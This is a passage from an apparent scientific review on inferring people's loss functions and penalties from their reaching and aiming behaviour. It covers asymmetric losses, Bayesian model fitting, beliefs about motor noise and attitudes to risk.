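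Applying this calculation to a 500-point penalty and a 100-point reward gives the earlier estimates of 240 and 1,100 points. These are only illustrations, because the experiment used circles and the calculation uses a strip.

If the same slopes held for much larger penalties, which nobody has shown, the two estimates would diverge rapidly. An L of 100 would be estimated as 22 for one person and about 580 for the other, and an L of 10,000 as about 520 and about 330,000, respectively.

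Penalties may be easier to infer for groups than for individuals. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, a regression of adults' actual aim points on their optimal ones gave a slope of 0.97. At that slope, an observer would infer an L of 4.7 when the true value was 5, and 87 when it was 100. But the optimal aim points accounted for only about half of the variation in the actual ones, so the close agreement is much weaker evidence about any one adult than about the group.

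An observer with data from several people should average their shifts before calculating a penalty. If two people have slopes of 0.68 and 1.38, the average slope is 1.03, which gives an estimate of about 115 when the true L is 100. Calculating L separately for each person and then averaging gives about 300, because the larger estimate dominates the average.

The slopes could also reflect mistaken beliefs about noise. In the error law, a person who underestimates their noise by 18% behaves exactly like someone with a slope of 0.68, and a person who overestimates it by 17% behaves like someone with a slope of 1.38. When the experimenter has set the penalty, these slopes look like mistakes about noise or about how to respond to it. When the penalty is unknown, the observer can't tell whether a person fears the penalty less or is overconfident about their precision. The observer can infer only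 the product σb² × ln(1 + L) from each aim, and changing the width of the strip doesn't separate the two factors.

Straub and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of people trying to reproduce a distance or a force. Their simulated person undershot the target and was penalized about two and a half times as much for an overshoot as for an equal undershoot. A different person might undershoot just as much because they expected targets to be close. When the researchers tried to infer both the penalty and the expectation, the two estimates traded off against each other. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

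In another simulation, Straub and colleagues replaced the asymmetric cost with a cost for effort and compared 90 trials at one level of perceptual uncertainty with 45 trials at each of two levels. Using two levels gave more precise estimates of both the person's expectation and the cost, because expectations matter more when people see less clearly, while the cost stays the same.

The strip allows a similar approach with motor noise. Suppose an experimenter adds noise with a known standard deviation σa, and the person takes it fully into account. Their believed variance rises from σb² to σb² + σa², and the change in their shift is:

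change in shift = σa² × ln(1 + L) / w

The unknown σb has dropped out. With an L of 100 and 4.5 mm of added noise on the 18 mm strip, the best shift grows by 5.2 mm, from 4.1 to 9.3 mm, and the observer can calculate L from that growth without knowing how precise the person believed they were beforehand. Sampling error is larger, however, because the observer has to estimate two aim points, one of them from noisier movements. With 40 movements at each noise level, 1 + L is uncertain by a factor of about seven in each direction, compared with four when the observer knows σb.

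## Recovering the shape of an unknown loss function

In the calculations so far, the observer knew where the penalty began and that it was constant beyond that line, so they had to infer only its size. Most real errors have no such line. Overshooting a parking space by 50 cm is worse than overshooting by 5 cm, but it's hard to say how much worse. The observer then has to infer a whole curve that gives the loss for every size of error in each direction. Researchers have tried to do this by skewing the errors people experience, offering people choices between pairs of outcomes, and fitting mathematical models of the whole decision.

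### Skewing the errors

Suppose someone fires nine shots at a mark, and they land 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9 mm to the right of it. The person can't change this scatter, but can move all nine shots to the left by aiming further left. How far left they should aim depends on their loss function. If the loss is the square of the error, the best correction is 3 mm, which puts the mean of the shots on the mark. If the loss is the size of the error, the best correction is 2 mm, which puts the median there. If the loss is the same for every miss, regardless of size, the person should not change their aim, because the most common landing place (the mode) is already on the mark.

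An experimenter who controls the scatter can therefore infer the loss function from the correction people settle on. The scatter must be skewed, because in a bell curve the mean, median and mode coincide and all three loss functions lead to the same aim.

Körding and Wolpert (2004) introduced this method in *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*. They varied how skewed people's errors were and recorded how the average performance changed. The loss rose roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, but more slowly when they were large, so a few large errors had less influence than they would under a squared loss. The single exponent that best described the whole curve was 1.72, which means that doubling an error multiplies the loss by about 3.3 instead of 4. The two exponents still lead to very similar aims. For the nine shots, the best correction is about 2.8 mm with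 an exponent of 1.72 and 3 mm with an exponent of 2.

*Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* applied the method to 24 people who controlled a signal with their muscles. Their corrections again fell between those for the size of the error and those for its square, and the best exponent was 1.69. But two other curves fitted just as well as the power. One of them, the inverted Gaussian, has this formula for an error e:

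loss = 1 − exp(−e² / 2γ²)

This loss function is close to a squared loss for errors much smaller than γ and then levels off, so all large misses are about equally bad. If γ is 10 mm, the loss for an error of 100 mm is about 2.5 times the loss for an error of 10 mm. Under a power loss with an exponent of 1.72, it is 52 times as large. Curves that match over the range of errors people made in an experiment can therefore differ greatly for larger errors, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how bad an accident would be.

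### What people can see of their errors

The correction also depends on the feedback people get. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) had 90 people reach for a target 500 times each without seeing their arm. On every reach, a computer shifted the cursor sideways by an amount drawn from a skewed distribution. People had to aim 5.4 mm to one side of the target to minimise their squared error, and 10.7 mm to the side to hit it as often as possible.

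Thirty of the participants saw a dot where the cursor ended up, and they settled on an aim close to 5.4 mm to the side. Another 30 learned only whether they had hit the target. When they hit it, the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and they earned 2 Canadian cents. This group aimed significantly further to the side, with a confidence interval from 7.1 to 10.8 mm. The aim that would have won the most, 10.7 mm, is only just inside that interval, so they may have stopped a little short of it. The last 30 got both kinds of feedback and behaved like those who saw only the dot, even though this meant fewer hits and less money.

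An observer would infer a squared loss from the people who saw the dot and a nearly equal loss for every miss from those who did not, even though everyone was told to hit the target. People who can't see how far they missed can't easily give large misses more weight, so an inferred loss function partly reflects the information they had. The people who got both kinds of feedback pose a bigger problem for the observer, because they saw the rewards and still did not maximise them. People in the touch-screen experiments moved their aim to protect their winnings, but they could see the penalty region and knew its value, whereas Cashaback and colleagues hid the shift that made a different aim more profitable.

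In another experiment, in which 30 people made 2,000 reaches each, Cashaback and colleagues estimated an average exponent of 1.99 (standard error 0.11). This was not statistically distinguishable from Körding and Wolpert's 1.72. They suggest that the range and shape of the added shifts might explain the difference, since some earlier work found that people become less sensitive to large errors when the shifts cover a wider range.

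Experimenters can also change people's loss functions by changing how they score errors. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* reports an interval-timing task in which people first received a skewed error score, and their inferred loss functions had a similar shape. When a new group of six received an ordinary score, an ordinary loss function best explained the responses of four, and the skewed one best explained nobody's. A loss function measured in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how the same people weigh errors elsewhere.

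### An off-centre aim without an asymmetric loss

All the loss functions in the nine-shot example are symmetric, but two of them shift the average endpoint to the right of the mark, by 3 mm for someone who cares only about the number of hits and by 1 mm for someone who minimises the size of the error. An observer who assumed a bell curve would mistake the 3 mm shift for fear of missing to the left. With a σ of 4 mm and an 18 mm strip, the strip formula would convert that shift into a penalty 28 times the reward, even though the person has no preference between left and right.

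Noise can be skewed without any help from an experimenter. The scatter of throws, forces and timed intervals usually grows with their size, and researchers often describe it with a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Straub and colleagues derive the best action for a squared loss with this kind of noise. If the person sees the target perfectly, their average response should be:

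average response = target × exp(−σr²)

Here σr is the motor noise on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.2 means a scatter of roughly 20%. With that much noise, a person who dislikes long and short throws equally should throw 4% short on average, or about 12 cm short of a target 3 metres away, because throwing less far reduces the scatter by enough to outweigh the small bias. An observer should therefore check the shape of the scatter, and whether it grows with distance, before treating an undershoot as a fear of overshooting.

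### Finding outcomes that people treat as equal

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people to choose directly between outcomes. Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues (2004), in *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, used this method to study the effort of resisting a force. Five people held the handle of a robot arm, which pushed their hand with two pulses that differed in strength and duration. They then chose which pulse to feel again, with instructions to pick the one that took less effort.

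If a person picks each of two pulses half the time, they presumably find them equally bad. The researchers started from four reference pulses, lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds, and found each match by adjusting the alternative over 40 choices. Joining the matches for one reference pulse gives an indifference curve, a line along which every combination of strength and duration is equally bad.

The researchers' simple candidates for the loss function did not predict the shape of the curves. They had considered three: the maximum force, the force multiplied by its duration, and the squared force multiplied by its duration. None of these makes a longer pulse preferable to a shorter one of the same strength, but people preferred a 2-second pulse to a 1-second one. Körding and colleagues think this is because the force took a fifth of the pulse's duration to build up, so people had more time to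 adjust to a long pulse. They argue that researchers who start with a hypothetical loss function are likely to miss such effects.

Choices of this kind reveal only the order of the losses. If one pulse has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 3, a person will make the same choices as if the losses were 4 and 9. To get a scale, the researchers found a smaller pulse that was as bad felt twice as the full pulse felt once, and assumed that two pulses have exactly twice the loss of one. On this assumption, the loss grew roughly as (force × duration)^1.1, which corresponds to two pulses with 73% of the strength and 73% of the duration being as bad as one full pulse. If the second pulse were more tiring than the first, so that a pair had 2.5 times the loss of one, the same choices would imply a power of about 1.5.

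Aiming under noise gives a scale without this assumption, because a person choosing an aim point weighs the chance of one error against the chance of another. But the scale then depends on their risk attitude as well. The choice method also required everyone to feel both pulses before choosing, so it can't be used for injuries and other accidents that nobody should have to experience.

### Three asymmetric loss functions

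Researchers who can't measure a loss function point by point usually assume a family of curves and estimate one or two parameters to choose a curve from it. Three families are common when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Below, e is the error, positive for an overshoot, and overshooting is worse than undershooting.

The asymmetric linear loss charges |e| for an undershoot and R × |e| for an overshoot. Pulling the aim back by a millimetre saves R on every movement that would have overshot and costs 1 on every movement that would have undershot. At the best aim these balance, which happens when the person overshoots on a fraction 1/(1 + R) of movements. If R is 5.3, that is about 16% of them, so with bell-curve noise the best aim is one σ short of the target. In general:

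δ = σ × Φ⁻¹(R / (1 + R))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations.

The asymmetric quadratic loss charges e² for an undershoot and R × e² for an overshoot. Because wide misses now count for more, the person has to balance the total distance of the overshoots against that of the undershoots. Writing d for δ/σ and φ for the height of the bell curve, the best aim satisfies:

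φ(d) − d × Φ(−d) = d / (R − 1)

A computer can solve this for d, and the best shift is again a fixed number of standard deviations.

The third family, Linex, is named for its mixture of linear and exponential parts:

loss = exp(ke) − ke − 1

The loss is almost symmetric for very small errors. For larger ones, the cost of an undershoot rises roughly linearly, while the cost of an overshoot rises roughly exponentially. A larger k makes the asymmetry appear at smaller errors. The best shift is δ = kσ²/2, which contains the square of the noise, as the strip formula does.

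The table shows what an observer would infer from a person with a σ of 4 mm who aims 4 mm short of the target.

| Assumed loss | Inferred value | Cost of a 20 mm overshoot compared with a 20 mm undershoot | Predicted shift if σ rises to 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric linear | R = 5.3 | 5.3 times | 8 mm |
| Asymmetric quadratic | R = 13 | 13 times | 8 mm |
| Linex | k = 0.5 per mm | about 2,400 times | 16 mm |

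All three curves explain the same aim perfectly, but the losses they assign to a 20 mm error differ by a factor of several hundred. Since 20 mm is five times this person's σ, they almost never overshoot by that much, and we can infer very little from their aim about the loss if they did.

Adding noise would show whether Linex is right, because Linex predicts twice the shift that the linear and quadratic losses do. It wouldn't separate those two, since both predict shifts proportional to σ. The experimenter could separate them with skewed noise, which changes the number of overshoots and their total distance by different amounts.

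Economists use the same kinds of loss function for forecasts, where predicting too high may be worse than predicting too low. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* concludes that the best forecast is then biased, and that the right amount of bias changes over time with the volatility of outcomes.

### Fitting a model of the whole decision

Straub and colleagues developed a way to estimate a loss function together with the other factors that affect a person's response. In their model, a person sees a target, such as a distance to throw, imprecisely and combines what they see with a prior belief about what targets are likely to be. This gives them a range of possible targets, some more probable than others. They then choose the action with the lowest expected loss, given those possibilities and their own motor noise, which makes the actual response differ from the action they chose.

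The unknowns are the person's perceptual uncertainty, prior belief, motor noise and loss function. For most loss functions, no formula gives the best action, so a computer has to search for it. Estimating the unknowns means repeating that search for every trial under many thousands of combinations of values, which is too slow to be practical.

A small neural network replaces the search. It takes one combination of values for the unknowns and one imprecise view of a target, and outputs an action. During training, a program generates random combinations, simulates possible targets and noisy responses for each, and calculates the average loss of the network's action. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats the process 500,000 times. The best actions don't need to be calculated in advance, because the loss function scores whatever action the network outputs. Training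 took about ten minutes for each family of loss functions.

Once the network is trained, a standard sampling algorithm tries values for the unknowns and keeps them in proportion to how well they explain the person's responses. The kept values form a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value is given the data. Drawing 20,000 samples for 60 trials took about ten seconds. The researchers checked the method on 100 simulated people with a squared loss, for which an exact formula exists, and the network recovered the true values as accurately as the formula did.

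They then compared seven loss functions on data from three earlier experiments, showing results for one person from each. In the first experiment, people threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away. The chosen person threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. In the model, this happened because the person expected targets to be at about the average distance. An asymmetric loss fitted this person slightly better than the others. In the second, people slid a simulated puck by holding down a button, and the data did not distinguish between the loss functions. In the third, people produced forces of 10 to 160 newtons. A loss equal to the size of the error plus a penalty for effort fitted the chosen person best, and Linex fitted worst.

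These results are more a demonstration of the method than a finding about people. They also show that different assumed loss functions led to very different estimates of what the person producing forces expected.

### Fear of overshooting or expecting a near target

The hardest problem for this approach is the trade-off from the previous section, between a person's fear of overshooting and their expectation that targets are near. The formula that Straub and colleagues derive for a squared loss with an added cost of effort, which also makes people undershoot, shows how such a trade-off arises. Leaving out a factor for noise, the person's intended response is:

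response = β × (expected target)^w × (seen target)^(1 − w)

Here β falls below 1 as effort is penalized more heavily. The weight w is the influence of the prior belief and grows as the person sees less clearly. At a single level of perceptual uncertainty, w is fixed and a lower β has exactly the same effect as a lower expected target, so no number of trials will separate them.

Adding a second level of uncertainty, the remedy from the previous section, changes w but not β. In the simulation that tested this remedy, β was 0.9, the expected target was 1.5, and w was 0.2 when the simulated person saw well and 0.5 when they saw badly. Someone with no effort cost could imitate this person by expecting a target of about 0.89 under good viewing, but they would have to expect about 1.2 under bad viewing. If they kept to 0.89, their responses under bad viewing would be about 15% too low, and the observer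 would notice.

Fear of overshooting is harder to separate from prior beliefs than effort is, because both fear and prior beliefs have more effect when people see less clearly. Still, a rough calculation suggests that the remedy could work for an asymmetric loss too. With the same two levels of uncertainty and a motor noise of 15%, a person for whom overshooting is about two and a half times as bad as undershooting would undershoot by about 6% under good viewing and 7% under bad viewing, while the weight on their prior belief would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The two effects grow at different rates, but an observer would need precise data to use this difference to separate them.

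Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, studied symmetric losses that are some power of the error. They proved that with one small level of perceptual noise, researchers can't determine both a person's prior belief and the power. With two or more levels and enough trials, researchers usually can, even without knowing how large the noise is at each level. In data from people judging the orientation of a pattern, 2,000 trials at one level barely distinguished the best-fitting power from the worst, but the same number split between two very different levels often separated them clearly. All the data together favoured a high power, such as 8, well above the 1.7 to 2 that researchers have found for reaching.

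The log-normal model that Straub and colleagues used is one of the rare exceptions. In that model, someone who minimises squared error and expects a target of 100 can behave exactly like someone who minimises absolute error and expects a target of 102, no matter how well either of them sees. This assumes negligible motor noise and a spread of about 20% in the targets they expect. Hahn and colleagues propose changing what people expect instead, for example by first training them on targets that fall into two separate clusters. In simulations of a timing task, this made the loss function recoverable. They leave asymmetric losses to future work.

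### Evidence from more people and tasks

The group that developed the neural-network method has since applied it more widely. In *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025) pooled each task's data across participants to compare loss functions for the task as a whole. Besides the bean-bag, puck and force data, they included experiments on reproducing time intervals and cycling a set distance. Asymmetric losses fitted best in all five tasks, and in four of them the best loss also included a cost for effort. A squared loss was never the best. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) again found that asymmetric losses always fitted best, and reported that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate the influence of effort from that of prior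 beliefs.

The result across all five tasks is striking and makes a squared loss look like a poor default, but it is weaker evidence that people feared one kind of error more than the other. People were trying to match a distance, a force or a duration, with no announced penalty to check the inferred asymmetry against. If the model has the wrong shape for people's prior beliefs or noise, an asymmetric loss may fit better only because it can account for bias that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Niehues and colleagues generally found no sign of trade-offs between different explanations, but the group estimates of effort and expected targets were wide for the force and puck tasks, which they say could indicate such trade-offs.

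The model also uses the same σr for the noise in people's responses and the noise they allow for when choosing an action, so it assumes that people know how variable they are. If they don't, the inferred asymmetry will be wrong, just as the inferred penalty was wrong on the strip. For example, suppose a person with an asymmetric linear loss has an R of 5.3 and a σ of 4 mm but believes their σ is 3 mm. They would aim only 3 mm short of the target, and an observer who used the true σ would infer an R of 3.4.

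## Measuring motor noise and what people believe about it

An observer can measure the actual scatter of a person's endpoints by recording enough movements. The person's belief about that scatter, which determines where they aim, is harder to measure.

### Measuring σ

Experimenters usually measure σ by removing the penalty and having people repeat the same movement many times. Without a penalty, people do best by aiming at the centre of the target, so the experimenter knows roughly where they are aiming and can treat deviations from that point as noise. The target, time limit, starting point, direction and distance should all match the main task.

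Zhang and colleagues had people start every reach from the space bar of a keyboard, 34.7 cm from the target, and gave them 400 milliseconds to touch a circle 14 mm across. Each person made 50 warm-up reaches and then 300 that counted. At the end, the computer picked eight of these at random, and the person earned $1 for each hit and lost $1 for each late touch. The researchers left late movements out of the analysis.

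Other experimenters use far fewer movements. *The type 1 submovement conundrum* (2024) describes a study that collected 30 correctly timed movements per person, then scaled the targets to cover between 38% and 95% of that person's endpoints. Thirty movements are enough to make a target roughly equally hard for different people, but not to infer a large penalty. With the typical error in σ, an observer could infer an L of 36 or 440 when the true value is 100. With 240 movements, the number used for each estimate in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the typical range narrows to 67–160.

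The experimenter can use the same movements to check the assumptions behind the calculation. One check is for constant bias, a gap between the average endpoint and the target's centre. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the average bias was under 1 mm, and no participant's bias was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a bias this small is worth subtracting.

The experimenter should also check whether endpoints scatter as much vertically as horizontally. With 240 movements, a standard test will detect a σ about 11% larger in one direction than in the other. All 18 of Zhang and colleagues' participants scattered more vertically, typically by a factor of 1.44. They were reaching up from a keyboard, and endpoints often scatter more along the direction of movement. For such a person, the relevant σ is the vertical one when the penalty is above the target and the horizontal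 one when it is to the left.

To check whether endpoints follow a bell curve, researchers sort them and plot them against the positions a bell curve would predict. The closer the plot is to a straight line, the better the match. Both studies found nearly straight lines. But this tests mainly the middle of the distribution, and the expected loss from a large penalty depends on the tail. On the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm and an L of 100, someone at the best aim point is 3.3σ from the penalty edge and would cross it about once in 1,900 movements. A session of 300 movements is too short to tell whether the true rate is once in 1,900 or once in 500.

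People who are still adjusting their aim during the measurement will also seem noisier than they are.

### Slowing down to be more accurate

A measured σ applies only to the speed at which the person was moving. People can usually reduce their scatter by slowing down, so without a time limit they partly choose their own noise level.

Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, tested whether people choose well. Sixteen people first touched a circle with a radius of 7 mm under four time limits, which for most of them ran from 400 to 775 milliseconds. A hit earned 100 points, and failing to touch the screen in time cost 700. In a second session there was no limit, but the reward for a hit shrank steadily to zero. The researchers used both sessions to fit a curve for each person:

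P(hit) = a × (1 − exp(−(t − t₀) / τ))

Here t is the average time from the target's appearance to the touch, and t₀ is the time below which the person never hits. The parameter a is the highest hit rate the person can reach, and τ sets how quickly they approach it.

The amount of noise a person should accept depends on how quickly the reward falls with time. Suppose t₀ is 250 ms, τ is 150 ms and a is 1. If the reward falls from 100 points to zero over 1,000 ms, this person should take about 475 ms and will hit the target 78% of the time. If it falls to zero over 770 ms, they should take about 430 ms and accept a hit rate of 70%.

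Thirteen of the 16 people scored as much as they would have with their own best timing, within the margin of error. They tended to be slightly slow and lost an average of 1.9 points per movement as a result. Dean and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the risk of winning nothing, or that faster movements took more effort. Accuracy depended more on how long people planned to take, estimated from their average time in each condition, than on how long a particular movement took. An observer should therefore measure σ separately for each pace a person adopts, rather than correct individual movements for their duration.

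Slowing down can make a person look less afraid of a penalty than they are. Someone with an L of 100 and a σ of 4 mm should shift their aim by 4.1 mm on the 18 mm strip. If they slow down until their σ is 3 mm, they need to shift it by only 2.3 mm. An observer who had measured σ at the faster pace would infer an L of about 12. A strict time limit prevents this in the laboratory. Elsewhere, the observer has to measure σ at the speed the person chose, and can also treat the slowing as a sign that the person is worried about something.

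### Choosing the easier target

People's winnings are weak evidence of whether they understand their own motor noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person in the 2003 touch-screen task who knows the variance of their endpoints but thinks they are spread evenly over a disc, when they actually follow a bell curve. Across six combinations of penalty and spacing, this person aimed, on average, less than 1 mm from the best point and earned 97% of the maximum.

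Zhang and colleagues therefore tested people's beliefs more directly. After the 300 reaches, the 18 participants saw a circle and a rectangle, one after the other, and said which would be easier to hit. They made 1,000 of these choices without reaching. They knew that at the end they would try to hit eight of the targets they had chosen, for $1 a hit. The computer adjusted the circle's size until the person chose each shape about equally often.

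The size of that matching circle shows how noisy the person believes their movements are. Endpoints cluster around the aim point, and a circle has more of its area near its centre than a long rectangle does, so a smaller circle can be just as easy to hit. For a 16 by 4 mm rectangle, someone who believes their σ is 4 mm should choose a circle of radius 3.8 mm, and someone who believes it is 8 mm should choose 4.3 mm. As the believed noise grows, the clustering matters less and the radius approaches 4.5 mm, where the two shapes have equal areas. Comparing upright rectangles with flat ones shows whether people know that their scatter is taller than it is wide.

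Ten people chose as if their endpoints followed a bell curve of roughly the right size. Four of them had a believed variance indistinguishable from the true one, four underestimated it and two overestimated it. All ten underestimated how elongated their scatter was, and eight of them treated it as round. The eight people outside this group chose more or less by area, which is what someone with enormous noise should do. For one person, the best-fitting bell curve had 889 times the true variance.

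Lack of practice doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a second experiment, 12 new people made 600 reaches before choosing, and two still chose by area. When they had to reach for each target they chose and saw where they landed, nobody chose by area, but six now underestimated their variance.

### What a mistaken belief does to the inferred penalty

The table uses the error law from the strip to show how much such beliefs could matter. It assumes an 18 mm strip, a true σ of 4 mm and a true L of 5. The person aims at the best point for the noise they believe they have, while the observer uses the true σ.

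| Believed variance | Aim shift | Share of maximum winnings | Inferred L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true variance | 0.4 mm | 98% | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.8 mm | 99% | 1.4 |
| Correct | 1.6 mm | 100% | 5 |
| Double | 3.2 mm | 97% | 35 |
| Four times | 6.4 mm | 79% | about 1,300 |

Zhang and colleagues describe people whose believed variance was between half and double the true variance as accurate or nearly so. Even for these people, the inferred penalty could be anything from 1.4 to 35 times the reward.

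The figure of 1,300 is hypothetical, because Zhang and colleagues measured choices between targets, not aims. The 2003 task also provides some evidence against such large overestimates in aiming. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who thought their variance was four times its true size would earn only 74% of the maximum in that task, and participants did much better. Underestimates are harder to rule out, because someone who thought their variance was a quarter of its true size would still earn 96%.

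Several researchers suspect that people underestimate their motor noise. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* suggests that its participants came too close to the penalty because they underestimated how variable their timing was. *Contrasting contributions of movement onset and duration to self‐evaluation* (2021) describes an earlier task in which people pressed a key in time with the last of three stimuli. They were overconfident, which could mean that they underestimated their variability or overvalued the rewards.

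### Aiming with lopsided noise

*Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* used where people aimed to test what they believed about their own motor noise. Nine people reached for a green circle with a red one above it, below it or to one side. In one session, a striped pattern filled the screen and sometimes drifted left or right when the finger was halfway to the target. The hand follows such a drift by reflex, and people had no time to correct the resulting error. For eight of the nine, the drifts roughly tripled the horizontal variance of their reaches and left the vertical variance unchanged.

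The eight people whose hands followed the drift shifted their aim further from the red circle, but by the same amount whether it was beside the green circle or above it. Their shifts closely matched what we would expect from someone who knew the average of their horizontal and vertical variances but thought the scatter was round. The ninth person's hand did not follow the drift, and their aim did not change.

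After 207 practice reaches with nothing at stake, the shifts were about the right size for round scatter from the first trials with a penalty, and they did not change over the next 720 reaches. People must therefore have learned something about the size of their errors during practice. If they had instead found their aim by backing away after each penalty, they would have started without a shift and ended with different shifts in the two directions. But ignoring the direction lowered the value of the eight people's aims to 72% of the maximum in the drift session, compared with 97% in the session without drift.

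This result is more encouraging for an observer than the choices between targets, because people's aims did reflect the overall size of their noise. But the observer would need to know that people average their noise across directions. Suppose a person's horizontal variance is three times their vertical variance, the true L is 5 and the strip formula applies. An observer who used the correct σ for each direction would infer an L of 2.3 from a penalty at the side and 35 from a penalty above.

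People may also respond less to other changes. When Wolf and colleagues altered participants' feedback about their eye movements, the participants became more cautious, but by a comparatively small amount.

### Betting on one's own accuracy

In *Feeling lucky?*, Fassold, Locke and Landy (2023) of New York University had 16 people reach for a dot without seeing their hand. After every third reach, participants bet on their accuracy by drawing a circle around the dot that was large enough, they thought, to include their endpoint. If it did, they won up to 10 points, with fewer points for larger circles and none for a radius of 70 mm or more.

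Under these rules, someone who relies only on their believed noise should draw a circle with a radius of about 20 mm if they think their σ is 10 mm, and about 32 mm if they think it is 20 mm. An experimenter can therefore infer a person's believed σ from their bet. The participants' actual σ was about 20 mm, for which the best fixed circle would capture 76% of endpoints. Their circles captured 75%, so as a group they seem to have known their noise quite well.

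For errors above 40 mm, the circles were almost always too small, which Fassold and colleagues interpret as a gamble on winning more points. However, ten of the 16 participants seemed to ignore where they felt their hand was and to draw much the same circle every time. If someone always draws a 32 mm circle, it will be too small for every error above 40 mm, even if they are neither overconfident nor inclined to gamble.

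*Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* (Evans and Landy, 2025) made the task harder by rotating the feedback 20 degrees away from people's real direction of movement for about half of each block of 100 reaches. The 16 participants had been warned that this would happen at some point. They bet with an arc instead of a circle, and their arcs captured 67% of the feedback locations. Someone with a constant σ of 3 degrees, about the group's average, should choose an arc that captures 93%. Some of that difference must come from the sudden start and end of each rotation, which nobody could predict. People did know that they had become less reliable, and they made their arcs more than 80% wider during the rotation than before it.

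In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (Evans, Taylor and Landy, 2025), 20 people reached toward a target while a cursor moved outward with their hand. A computer set the cursor's direction, which swung up to 10 degrees to either side of the target. People knew the cursor was false and tried to ignore it, yet everyone's hand drifted the opposite way without their noticing. The arcs they drew captured their hand's true direction on only 39% of reaches. In another session, they first pointed to where they thought their hand was and then drew an arc around that direction, which captured the true direction on 27% of reaches.

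Neither study found better self-knowledge in its participants than Zhang and colleagues did. People bet sensibly when they regularly saw where their movements landed and conditions stayed the same, as in *Feeling lucky?*, and badly when the feedback was false. The low scores in the last study don't show that people misjudged their σ, because the drift shifted the centre of their endpoints as well as changing the spread. As Evans and colleagues point out, people who had noticed the drift would have corrected it.

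### Measuring believed noise separately

The choice task is the cleanest way to measure believed noise without involving a penalty. Both targets pay the same, so a person's choice depends only on which one they think they are more likely to hit, not on how much they value the money or dislike risk. However, the task takes hundreds of choices and becomes imprecise when believed noise is large. In the rectangle example, the radius of the matching circle differs by only 0.2 mm between a believed σ of 8 mm and an infinite one.

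Bets are quicker and give a number after every movement. But a person who enjoys gambling will draw a smaller circle than a cautious person with the same beliefs, and anyone who can feel where their hand landed will adjust the circle to that one movement. Asking for the bet before the movement would prevent that adjustment.

An experimenter can also supply the noise, as Määttänen and colleagues did with their virtual gun. The experimenter then knows σ exactly, but learns nothing about what people believe about the noise in their own hand movements.

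Even people with correct information may aim badly. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, used a task in which the score rose up to a line and fell to zero beyond it. After every 50 reaches, 11 people saw a display of all their endpoints from that block, while 10 others saw no display. On the second day, the group that saw the display aimed an average of 3.9 mm from the best point and the other group aimed 3.0 mm from it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People still chose poorly when they only had to slide a drawing of the scatter into the best position. Ota and colleagues conclude that people mostly have the information but fail to use it correctly. A person's believed σ, measured with choices or bets, may therefore not predict their aim.

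An observer can get around this by calibrating each person with a known penalty. If the same person aims at the same strip, once with a known penalty ratio Lk and once with an unknown ratio Lu, the strip formula gives:

ln(1 + Lu) / ln(1 + Lk) = shift for the unknown penalty / shift for the known penalty

The observer doesn't need to know how much noise a person believes they have, because it cancels out in the ratio of the two shifts, as does any habit of shifting by a fixed proportion too much or too little. For example, if a person shifts by 2.4 mm for a known L of 5 and by 6 mm for the unknown penalty, the ratio is 2.5 and the unknown L is about 87. The shifts still need to be measured precisely, because an error of 0.3 mm in the first shift, which is typical after about 160 movements with a σ of 4 mm, would change the estimate to about 50 or 170. The method also assumes that people respond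 to the unknown penalty in the same way as to the known one.

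## Separating the size of a penalty from attitudes to risk

Even when an observer and a person both know the person's σ exactly, the observer can infer from an aim point only the penalty as the person weighs it. On the 18 mm strip, with a σ of 4 mm and a penalty of five times the reward, someone who gives won and lost points equal weight should shift by 1.6 mm. Someone who counts each lost point as two should shift by 2.1 mm, and so should someone who weighs points equally but faces a penalty of ten times the reward. The observer could not tell these last two people apart by their endpoints, however many movements were recorded.

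Giving losses more weight than equal gains is loss aversion. If λ is the weight of a lost point relative to a won one, the strip formula becomes:

δ = σ² × ln(1 + λL) / w

The formula contains λ and L only as a product. Adding known noise lets an observer separate L from a person's believed noise, but neither added noise nor a change in the strip's width can separate L from λ. With overlapping circles, weighting losses more heavily is only approximately equivalent to raising the penalty, because a touch in the overlap also earns 100 points, for a net score of −400. Counting that loss double gives −800, while doubling the 500-point penalty gives −900.

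People can be loss-averse about effort as well as points. In *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making* (2019), participants reached against a resistance, then accepted or rejected lotteries that could make later reaches easier or harder than a reference level. They avoided increases in effort more strongly than they sought decreases.

### Variance and distorted probabilities

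Some people also care how much their winnings vary. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, borrow a formula from finance for this:

value = average payoff − θ × variance of payoff

People with a positive θ are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike variance, and those with a negative θ are risk-seeking. If payoffs are measured in units of the reward, someone with a θ of 0.1 would accept a sure 47.5 points in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. This dislike is mild, but the variance grows with the square of the penalty, so it strongly influences aim when the penalty is severe.

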